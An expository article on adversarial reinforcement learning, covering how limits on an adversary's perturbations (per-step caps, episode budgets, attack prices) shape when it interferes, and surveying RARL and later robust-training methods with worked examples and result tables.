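# Adversaries with a limited budget that learn when to perturb a reinforcement-learning agent

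## What is a perturbation budget?

A perturbation budget, or attack budget, is a limit that researchers place on an adversary's ability to interfere with a reinforcement-learning agent. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Agents that do well in training can fail badly when a sensor drifts, a motor slips or a web service stops responding. To find such weaknesses, researchers add an adversary, a second decision-maker that interferes with the agent and earns reward when the agent does badly. Each act of interference is called a perturbation. Researchers limit the adversary because one with unlimited powers could make any agent fail, and they would learn nothing new from that.

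A perturbation budget is often a limit on the size of each perturbation. It can also be a limit on how many perturbations the adversary may make during an episode, in which case the adversary has to learn when to perturb the agent as well as how.

### The agent's decision problem

Most work in the field models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

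A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 40 steps away counts for about two thirds of its face value. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows π. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows π after that:

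Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

An adversary can also use Q-values to choose when to perturb the agent. A wrong action barely reduces the agent's return when all actions have similar Q-values, but a single mistake can lose most of the episode's return when one action's Q-value is far above the rest.

### What the adversary adds

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. The step-by-step version is the stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step both players act, and their actions together determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return against the adversary that hurts that policy most. It solves max over π of min over ν of E[G], where π is the agent's policy and ν is the adversary's. The agent therefore prepares for the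 worst opponent the rules allow, and if the rules are too loose, it learns to guard against attacks that will never happen.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sorts perturbations by whether they alter observations, actions or dynamics. The adversary may change an observation, so that the agent sees a shifted image of an unchanged world. It may change an action, so that the car turns by a different angle from the one the agent chose. Or it may change the dynamics, for instance by speeding up the surrounding traffic. A false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas altered dynamics affect it directly. When an agent works through software tools, the adversary can alter a tool's response, which may change the dynamics or only the observation. If a command to save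 a file times out before the file reaches the disk, the adversary has changed what happens in the world. If the file is saved but the tool reports an error, only the observation is false.

### Three ways to limit it

A **per-step limit** caps the size or probability of a perturbation at each step, but not the number of perturbed steps. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) use "attack budget" in this sense in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, where the attacker may, at every step, show the agent any observation within a distance ε of the true state. Schott and colleagues use "perturbation budget" in the same way. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates the two meanings more carefully, with a magnitude constraint on the size of each perturbation and a volume constraint on how much data the attacker may alter.

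An **episode budget**, B, is the largest number of steps that the adversary may perturb in one episode. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) define bₜ as 1 if the adversary acts at step t and 0 if it does not. The agent receives sₜ + bₜδₜ, where δₜ is the perturbation, and the sum of all the bₜ may not exceed B. An adversary can have both an episode budget and a per-step limit. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) attack simulated self-driving cars, bounding the size of each perturbation by ε and keeping the number of perturbations far below the number of steps. Their adversary's input includes the number of attacks it has left. It needs this number because a traffic situation that is worth attacking with five attacks left may not be worth attacking with only one.

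*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) justifies capping the number of perturbations at B by arguing that if failures are rare and independent, many seldom occur in the same episode. Suppose each of 40 steps fails with probability 0.05. Two fail on average, and the paper's bound gives at least a 95% chance that no more than six do. The bound is loose, and an exact calculation lowers six to four. An agent that can cope with an adversary with B = 6 can therefore cope with nearly all such episodes, with some margin, because random failures do less harm than failures an adversary places to do damage.

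An **attack price**, λ, replaces the cap with a penalty for each perturbation. The adversary may act as often as it likes, but it maximizes the harm done minus λ times the number of perturbations. The agent does not receive the penalty, so the two payoffs no longer sum to zero. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their adversary two choices at each step, None and Attack, and subtracted from its reward the share of steps it had attacked so far. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained an adversary to jam the link between a controller and a machine, and varied the penalty weight on jamming over two orders of magnitude. They describe this sweep as a Lagrangian traversal of the count budget, meaning that changing the weight changes the typical amount of jamming. Their penalty is only roughly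 a fixed amount per perturbation, because it grows with the square of a moving average of jam length and so is larger for one burst of jamming than for the same jamming spread out.

### Why only two of the limits create a problem of timing

In an example episode of 40 steps, a perturbation lowers the agent's expected return by 10 points at each of four decisive steps and by 1 point at each of the other 36. For simplicity, we assume that the losses add up.

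Under a per-step limit, the adversary perturbs all 40 steps and removes 76 points. It still has to choose what to do at each step, and in a real task the best choice is sometimes to do nothing, since a poorly chosen perturbation can help the agent. But doing nothing at step 5 does not let the adversary do more at step 30. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) describes such a limit, in which the attacker's resources refill at every time step and unused resources do not carry over.

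With an episode budget of B = 4, the adversary can choose its four steps out of 40 in 91,390 ways. The best choice, the four decisive steps, removes 40 points. Four steps picked at random remove 7.6 on average, and four ordinary steps at the start remove 4. The perturbations are equally strong in all three cases, and only their timing differs. A penalty of λ per perturbation, used instead of a budget, can lead the adversary to the same best choice. At λ = 5 it perturbs only the four decisive steps, since each removes 10 points and incurs a penalty of 5. At λ = 0.5 it perturbs every step, and at λ = 12 it perturbs none.

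Real tasks have steps this unequal. Lin and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where a perturbation has no effect while the ball is far from the agent's paddle but can make the agent miss when the ball is close. They also note that an episode of L steps allows 2^L ways to choose which steps to attack, or about a trillion for 40 steps, so trying them all is impractical.

A budget and a fixed penalty λ for each perturbation can lead to different decisions. Suppose the adversary has one perturbation left and the present step is worth 6 points. A 10-point step may come later; otherwise, only 1-point steps remain. If the chance of the 10-point step is 0.5, waiting is worth 5.5 points on average, so the adversary should perturb now. If the chance is 0.6, waiting is worth 6.4 points, so it should wait. With a penalty of 5 instead of a budget, the adversary would perturb at both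 the 6-point step and any later 10-point step, because each is worth more than the penalty. The penalty sets the same threshold throughout the episode, while the threshold under a budget depends on how many perturbations are left and which steps may still come. A penalty also controls the number of perturbations only loosely. In an episode with nine decisive steps, an adversary with λ = 5 would perturb all nine.

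*ACReL* (2021) illustrates the choice between using a budget early and saving it. Its agent crosses a grid that contains lava, and its adversary has a fixed budget that limits the total amount of distortion to the agent's movements over the episode, not the number of distortions. In one run, the adversary used its whole budget at the start and pushed the agent into the lava. In another, it also used everything at the start, but failed and could do nothing afterwards. In a third, it saved part of its budget until the agent had to pass near the lava on its way to the goal, then used the rest to move the agent right beside the lava. An adversary that knows all the transition probabilities can solve this kind of problem exactly by working backwards from the last step, as Mannor and colleagues showed for a budget defined as a count. Otherwise, it has to learn a timing policy, a rule for deciding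 at each step whether to perturb.

### Test or teacher

The term "adversarial reinforcement learning" covers two quite different experiments. In one, the agent's policy is frozen while the adversary learns. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP. Its state is the true state of the world, its action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The adversary can therefore use any standard learning algorithm, and Li and colleagues and Haroon and colleagues both take this approach. This experiment tests one particular agent for weaknesses, and a low score for the agent does not show that training against the same adversary would help.

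In joint training, the agent and the adversary both learn, in turns or at once, and the agent learns to withstand the adversary's perturbations. The best-known version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Each side has to adapt to an opponent that keeps changing. Schott and colleagues warn that training becomes unstable if the adversary changes too fast, and that an agent trained too long against one version of the adversary overfits to it and forgets how to handle earlier ones. Venkatesh and colleagues also say that alternating training takes a lot of computation and may be unstable. Freezing the adversary and training only the agent avoids the instability, but the agent can then overfit to that adversary and remain vulnerable to others.

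### Adaptive adversaries and fixed schedules

An adaptive adversary chooses each perturbation after seeing the episode so far, whereas the timing of a schedule fixed in advance doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) tests agents against two such schedules, one that switches a strong attack on periodically and one that toggles it with probability p at regular intervals.

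Mannor and colleagues illustrate the difference with an action that leads to one of two states, where the adversary may interfere in only one of them. An adaptive adversary waits to see which state the agent reaches and interferes there. A non-adaptive adversary has to choose the state beforehand, so if the two are equally likely, it wastes its only perturbation half the time. The adaptive adversary has the same advantage in the 40-step example if the decisive steps fall in different places each episode. If every position is equally likely, any fixed schedule of four perturbations removes 7.6 points on average, no better than picking steps at random, while an adversary that recognizes a decisive step when the agent reaches it still removes 40.

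### Language models as agents

A language model that uses tools fits the same framework. The model is the policy, and its observation is text consisting of the task, its own earlier messages and the responses of its tools. An action is its next message, which usually contains a tool call, such as a search, a database query or a command to run a program. Running the tool serves as the transition, and the reward often arrives only at the end, when a checker determines whether the task is done. An episode of 40 steps is a series of 40 tool calls. A tool failure is a call that returns an error, a timeout, or a wrong or incomplete result. Making calls fail with a fixed probability, regardless of what the agent is doing, is random injection, which is one of the blind schedules. An adversary with an episode budget of B = 4 would instead decide, call by call, which four of the 40 to make fail.

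Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training such agents, has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt a reward. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed with reward 1 and the rest fail with reward 0, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25 before the division. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

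## How does robust adversarial reinforcement learning train against a learned opponent?

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) is the best-known form of joint training. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues developed it for simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They built on a 2005 proposal by Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, which came from H∞ control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance they may meet. Many later joint-training methods start from RARL or use it as a baseline.

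### Forces in place of modelling errors

A robot that learns in simulation often fails on real hardware because some mass or friction in the simulator is slightly wrong. One remedy is to train on many values of each uncertain quantity, but nobody can list everything that might differ. Pinto and colleagues instead represented these errors as forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts much like an extra force at the point of contact, opposing the motion. They reasoned that an agent able to withstand all such forces should also withstand the errors that the forces imitate.

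The possible forces are far too many to try them all, so a second policy, the adversary, learns which ones do damage. The researcher chooses where on the robot's body the adversary may push, and can use knowledge of the robot's weak spots to do so. The adversary can also have abilities that the agent lacks.

Pinto and colleagues wanted to maximize the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst share α of cases. They chose this over the average across all plausible versions of the world because a policy with a good average can still fail in many of them. With 100 equally likely versions and α = 0.1, only the returns in the worst ten are averaged. RARL uses an adversary to steer episodes towards the bad cases instead of computing this quantity, and the limit on the adversary's force takes the place of α. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller and worse share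 of cases, and an adversary with no force gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The alternating updates

Both players observe the state at every step. An exact solution of their zero-sum game would take far too much computation when actions are continuous. RARL approximates it by training the players in turns:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both players act, and update the agent from its rewards. Do this a set number of times.
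3. Freeze the agent. Run new batches, and update the adversary from the same rewards with the sign reversed.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

Any policy-learning algorithm can make the updates. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change a policy. Their baseline was TRPO without an adversary.

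### What the 2017 experiments found

The experiments used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 50 policies trained per task from different random starts. The table gives the return of each method's best policy when tested without any disturbance.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
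| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The best RARL policy was about 7% ahead on HalfCheetah and 8% ahead on Walker2D, and about 1% behind on Swimmer and Hopper. Across all 50 policies, RARL had the higher mean return on all four of these tasks, and its results on Hopper varied much less from run to run. Both methods solved the pendulum task easily. These tests had no adversary, so it is a little surprising that training against one helped. Pinto and colleagues compare the effect to hard-example mining, in which a learner spends more of its training on the cases it gets wrong.

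"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" reports two further tests of robustness. The first froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it, and the RARL agents kept more of their return than the baseline agents. The second removed the adversary and changed the robot's mass, the friction, or both. The baseline's return fell sharply when friction differed from its training value. The RARL agents lost less, and they did better than the baseline for most combinations of mass and friction. The second result is better evidence for the idea behind the method, because the agents had trained only against forces and never with a changed mass.

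### An adversary with nothing to save

This adversary is limited only in how much force it can apply at each step. Because it can push at every step, it has no reason to wait for a better moment and learns only how to push.

The adversary learns to adapt its pushes to the state with some skill, but it does not ration them. When the pendulum's cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the agent could have steadied the pole by slowing down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air, then pushed to counter gravity and reduce friction once the foot landed.

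RARL needs a limit on the adversary's strength, which researchers still set by hand for each task. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the sampled episodes and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task. The agent then fails whatever it tries and has little to learn from. *UACER* (2025), which trains a group of value estimators to stabilize RARL, caps the force separately in each environment to prevent the agent's policy from collapsing.

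### How taking turns can destabilize training

A moderate force limit does not guarantee that the alternating updates will work. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in a system simple enough to check by hand. Its state is a single number x, which the agent tries to keep near zero:

xₜ₊₁ = 2.7xₜ − 0.45uₜ − 0.15wₜ

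Here u is the agent's action and w is the adversary's disturbance. Each player's policy is also a single number, K for the agent (u = −Kx) and L for the adversary (w = −Lx), so each step multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable if this multiplier is between −1 and 1. The cost of a step is x² + u² − 2.0736w², which the agent minimizes and the adversary maximizes. The last term penalizes the adversary for the size of its disturbance.

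Suppose the agent starts with K = −4.6. Without a disturbance, the multiplier is 0.63, so x shrinks by more than a third at each step. The agent is then held fixed while the adversary learns. Raising L increases both the cost and the multiplier, which reaches 1 when L is about 2.5. From that point, x no longer dies away, and the total cost grows without limit. The adversary's penalty is too small to stop it before then, so it has no best policy that keeps the system stable. Zhang and colleagues found that the adversary's updates moved directly toward the unstable region even with a very small step size.

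A better starting point, such as K = −6.6, avoids this failure but may lead to another. The adversary now has a best response, L ≈ −2.56, and the system remains stable. But if the adversary is then frozen and the agent is trained for long enough, the agent destabilizes the system itself. It does so because of the last term of the cost, which penalizes the adversary's disturbance. The frozen adversary's disturbance grows in proportion to x, and because the game is zero-sum, the adversary's penalty counts as the agent's gain. With the adversary fixed at L = −2.56, the agent's total cost falls without limit as the multiplier approaches 1. Neither player is making a mistake, since each is fully exploiting an opponent that cannot respond.

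Their remedy is to recompute the adversary's best response after every small update to the agent. They proved that if the first K can withstand the worst disturbance, every later K can too, and that the agent's policy converges to the equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/N after N updates. If the first K can't withstand it, a preliminary stage can adjust K until it can. When they started again from K = −4.6 and ran this stage first, even simple alternation with one update each reached the equilibrium, at K ≈ −5.5 and L ≈ 0.88. The proof covers only linear systems with quadratic costs. With neural networks, solving for the adversary's best response after every agent update would also take a great deal of computation.

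The agent and the adversary may also learn at different speeds. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The adversary then improves faster than the agent, and training may leave the agent less robust than before. They add a constraint from control theory to keep the system stable while both learn.

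### Overfitting to one opponent

Even when training converges, the agent may have learned to beat only one adversary. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north in that state, and may fall if the wind stops or comes from the south. Varying the wind at random from step to step helps little, because the gusts cancel out on average. The robot needs to learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side, and a single adversary of the usual kind cannot teach it that.

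They therefore trained the agent against several adversaries with different random starting parameters. Before each episode the program picked one at random, and each adversary learned only from its own episodes. If the agent specialized against one adversary, the others could exploit that. The adversaries altered the agent's action directly, adding a disturbance of up to a quarter of its maximum action. This is an action-robust formulation, whereas the adversaries in RARL push on chosen body parts.

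Vinitsky and colleagues measured overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs. Agents trained against three did about equally well against their own adversaries and those from other runs. An agent's return against the adversary it trained with is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Testing it against a newly trained adversary, as Pinto and colleagues did, is fairer.

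They also tested the agents under altered physics, with no adversary. The first set of tests changed the torso's mass and the overall friction, and a harder, held-out set gave different body parts extreme friction values. The last column of the table shows domain randomization, which uses no adversary and draws a new mass and friction for each training episode. It drew these values from the same ranges as the first set of tests, so it had an advantage there. All figures are mean returns over ten runs.

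| Robot and test | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah, mass and friction | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| Half-Cheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
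| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

On the first set of tests, training against a single adversary made almost no difference or did slight harm. This conflicts with the 2017 results, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL's carefully chosen points of attack explain the difference. Training against several adversaries helped a great deal on Hopper, moderately on Half-Cheetah and very little on Ant. On Hopper, held-out return rose as adversaries were added, up to three, and then roughly declined, perhaps because the number of training steps stayed the same and each adversary got a smaller share of them.

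Domain randomization, which uses random variation instead of a learned opponent, did best on Hopper and Ant. On Half-Cheetah it did worse than no robust training, because the agent had learned to do well at low friction but not over the rest of the range. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization did best there too.

### Adding noise to the updates

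A population approximates a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random among several policies. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) looks for mixed strategies with only one network per player. Its method adds random noise to every update of both networks and reduces the noise over training. The parameters then move through a range of good policies instead of stopping at the first point where the gradient vanishes.

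Gradient methods can converge to points that are not equilibria, as a small game shows. The agent chooses θ to maximize θ²ω² − θω, and the adversary chooses ω to minimize it. The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, but the gradient is also zero wherever θω = 0.5. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that if θω starts above 0.5, ordinary gradient methods converge to that curve in the limit of very small steps. With noise, the parameters on average move off the curve and towards the equilibrium.

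They then ran eight MuJoCo tasks with five random seeds each, again with an adversary that altered actions, now contributing 10% of each executed action. Under changed masses and frictions, the noisy updates generally gave higher returns than two gradient-based methods. In another experiment, they trained an agent with noisy updates and no adversary, and it was at least as robust as the agents trained against an adversary with gradient methods. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the noise rather than the opponent.

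### Starting with a clumsy adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduces quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), which starts with an easy game and makes it harder by lowering a temperature that controls how rational the adversary is. At a very high temperature, the adversary acts at random. At intermediate temperatures, it favours harmful actions but often takes others. As the temperature approaches zero, it always takes the most harmful action it knows, as in RARL.

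The temperature falls at a rate that depends on the agent's performance. In each round, the program draws several temperatures from a probability distribution, trains both players at those temperatures, and then shifts the distribution towards zero, which makes the adversary more competent. One constraint limits the shift so that the agent's expected return stays above a chosen floor, and a second keeps each shift small.

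Reddi and colleagues compared QARL on 15 MuJoCo tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, which they trained without an adversary. They measured performance against a new adversary trained on the frozen agent, and robustness under changed physical properties with no adversary. QARL scored 4.2% above SAC in performance and 48.7% above it in robustness. Agents trained with the noisy updates of Kamalaruban and colleagues scored 16.6% below SAC in performance and 20.0% above it in robustness. RARL scored 10.1% above SAC in robustness but 5.7% below it in performance, so under the strong forces used in this comparison, RARL agents did worse against an adversary than agents trained without one.

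Reddi and colleagues also tried raising the adversary's maximum force gradually, on the same kind of automatic schedule. This did worse than SAC on both measures, by 14.7% and 3.3%, so the choice of what to increase mattered a lot. In QARL the adversary had its full force from the start but at first used it at random, so the agent presumably got used to strong pushes before it faced well-aimed ones. In a separate task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze against a side wind. The QARL agent learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it withstood four times the force it had met in training. The RARL agent did not learn to solve the maze.

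A curriculum can also control how often perturbations occur. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), the probability of a perturbation increases during training, either linearly or in response to the agent's performance. Agents trained on the linear schedule overfitted to disturbed conditions and performed worse under normal ones, and the adaptive schedule reduced this loss. This approach is closer to limiting the number of perturbations, but it controls only their frequency, and the adversary does not choose when they occur.

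Most of these comparisons come from the inventors of the winning method. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader one, putting 17 robust algorithms, including RARL, into one library and testing them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust algorithms beat the standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. This is a reason for caution about the 2017 inference, based on a handful of tasks, that an agent that withstands forces will also withstand modelling errors.

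### Changing what the adversary is rewarded for

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) extended QARL with a method called RACER. They argue that an agent learns little from a push it receives when it is already falling. RACER changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) measures how much danger the agent is in. For a walking robot, R rises when the torso drops below a set height, when the body tilts, or when the robot moves too fast. The adversary therefore loses reward while the agent is in danger and earns more if it lets the agent recover.

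The second change is to the value estimates. SAC trains two networks, called critics, to estimate Q-values, and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating them. Under attack, the critics can disagree widely, and the lower estimate is then often much too low. RACER adds a penalty on their disagreement, scaled to the size of the Q-values.

Wu and colleagues trained agents on four tasks with five random seeds, then tested each frozen agent against a new adversary. The table gives mean returns with standard deviations.

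| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

The mean was 18% higher than QARL's on Walker-Run, 31% higher on Hopper-Stand and 6% higher on Cheetah-Run, and almost the same on Cartpole-Balance. Each gain is smaller than the spread between runs, and with five runs per method the gains are suggestive at best. Wu and colleagues did not attack the SAC agents, so the comparison does not show whether an agent trained without an adversary would have done worse. The disagreement penalty needs careful tuning. On all four tasks, it raised the average return under changed physics at its best setting, but at ten times that strength the return was lower than with no penalty.

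A smaller experiment on Walker-Run is more relevant to timing. Wu and colleagues compared adversaries that attacked less when the agent was in danger, attacked more, or ignored the danger. The agent learned best and most steadily against the adversary that attacked less, and worst against the one that attacked more. So the moments when a push does the most damage may be poor times to train the agent. However, RACER's adversary has no total budget. It acts at every step, with a maximum force of 1.0 on three of the tasks and 0.005 on Cartpole.

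*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) comes closer to limiting disturbances over the whole episode. Its adversary maximizes the ratio of the agent's total cost to the total squared size of the disturbances. Doubling the force of every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. On a double pendulum, the method had the lowest cost of all those tested at every level of force, including one beyond the training range, and in eight of nine tests with changed masses. Its advantage was less clear on the easier single pendulum.

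This adversary is penalized for the size of its pushes, not their number. One push of strength 1 adds 1 to the denominator, while ten pushes of strength 0.1 together add only 0.1, although the total push is the same. The ratio therefore favours many weak pushes spread over the episode. Under an episode budget, the ten weak pushes would use up ten times as much of the budget as the single strong one.

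## What changes when the adversary alters actions or observations?

The adversaries in RARL push on a robot's body, so researchers have to choose the points of attack and need a simulator that accepts outside forces. An adversary that alters the agent's actions or observations avoids both requirements because it works on the signals between the agent and its environment. Altered actions are harder to defend against than altered observations, because an adversary that replaces actions can make the agent do anything, however good the agent's policy is. An adversary that falsifies observations can only cause actions that the policy would choose after some permitted false observation, so changing the policy can weaken the attack.

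### Two ways to corrupt an action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two games in which the agent's chosen action may not be the one that the environment receives. In the **probabilistic action-robust MDP**, a biased coin decides at each step whose action counts. The adversary takes over with probability α, so the combined policy is

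π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α ν(a | s)

In the **noisy action-robust MDP**, the environment receives a blend of the two actions at every step:

executed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic game to an occasional sudden shove, and the noisy game to a constant force, such as a robot being heavier than expected. Blending only makes sense for actions that are numbers, like the torque of a motor. "Open the file" and "delete the file" can't be blended, but one of them can still be picked at random.

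The agent never needs to randomize in the probabilistic game. Only one player acts at a time, so the value of a state splits into separate terms for the two players:

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b)

Neither player's choice appears in the other's term, so each can use a deterministic policy that takes the action with the best Q-value from its own point of view.

In the noisy game, the executed action combines both players' actions, and the agent can do better by being unpredictable. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single state in which both players choose a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action. When α = 0.1, the executed action is 0.9 times the agent's number plus 0.1 times the adversary's. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, so the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead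 plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary doesn't know which direction to push in. If the adversary plays b, the average reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², so it does best to play 0, and the agent gets 0.81.

The probabilistic game also has a training procedure that provably converges when the number of states is finite. Each round computes the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then replaces a share η of the adversary's policy with its most harmful one-step response. This multiplies the distance to the equilibrium value by at most 1 − η + γη per round, which is 0.99 for η = 1 and γ = 0.99. Bounded rewards and discounting rule out the costs that grow without bound in Zhang, Hu and Başar's linear system. But the proof requires an exact solution for the agent in every round, which neural networks don't provide.

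Tessler and colleagues built both games into DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions. They tuned the settings on Hopper, trying values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 with five training runs each. They then tested the agents without an adversary, on robots with masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could change the results radically. They then used α = 0.1 on other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. On most of these tasks, both versions beat ordinary DDPG, whether the mass changed, random actions replaced some of the agent's, or nothing disturbed the agent. On InvertedPendulum, however, the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for a task in which one bad action can topple the pole.

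In a follow-up experiment, the agent gathered its training data undisturbed but was still updated as if an adversary were present. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version lost its advantage, so the agent apparently had to experience the takeovers and their consequences to benefit from them. Part of the benefit may have come from exploration, because agents in the probabilistic game beat the DDPG baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to its actions.

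### A fixed rate leaves timing to chance

In the probabilistic game, the adversary acts at each step with probability α and cannot choose when. In an episode of 40 steps with α = 0.1, it acts four times on average, about as often as an adversary with an episode budget of B = 4. But it has only a one in ten chance of acting at any given decisive step. In the earlier example with four decisive steps, it misses all four in about 66% of episodes. On average, it does no more harm than four perturbations placed at random.

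An adversary that gets control at step 5 can steer the agent towards a place where another takeover would do more harm, but it cannot decline a takeover at step 5 to make one at step 30 more likely. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) treats the takeover probability as a maximum, ρ, instead of a fixed value, but this does not change the worst case. The most harmful action available is never better for the agent than the action the agent chose, so the adversary loses nothing by using its full probability at every step.

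Tessler and colleagues mention that α could depend on the state. A researcher could then raise it wherever a mistake looks especially harmful. The takeovers would come at better moments, but because the researcher would choose those moments, the agent would learn nothing about weak points the researcher had overlooked.

### False observations of a true state

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model for false observations, the **state-adversarial MDP** (SA-MDP). The model extends an ordinary MDP with a set O(s) of observations that the adversary may show when the true state is s. The set usually contains states close to s, such as all positions within the error of a GPS receiver. At each step the adversary picks an observation ŝ from O(s), the agent chooses its action from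 π(a | ŝ), and the environment moves on from the true state s. For example, if the observation places a car a metre to the left of its true position, the agent steers for the wrong position and may hit a wall.

Against a frozen agent without memory, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, because the agent acts as part of the environment. When the adversary shows ŝ in state s, the chance of reaching s′ is

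p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a), summed over the agent's actions a.

These probabilities depend only on the true state and the adversary's choice, which is all that an MDP requires. The worst-case value of the agent's policy therefore satisfies an equation of the usual kind:

V(s) = min over ŝ in O(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to any starting guess converges to the solution. The best adversary also needs neither memory nor randomness, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that uses neither.

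The agent's problem is harder. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy, one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no such policy among those that depend only on the current observation, even if the agent can randomize. Their example has three states, but two are enough.

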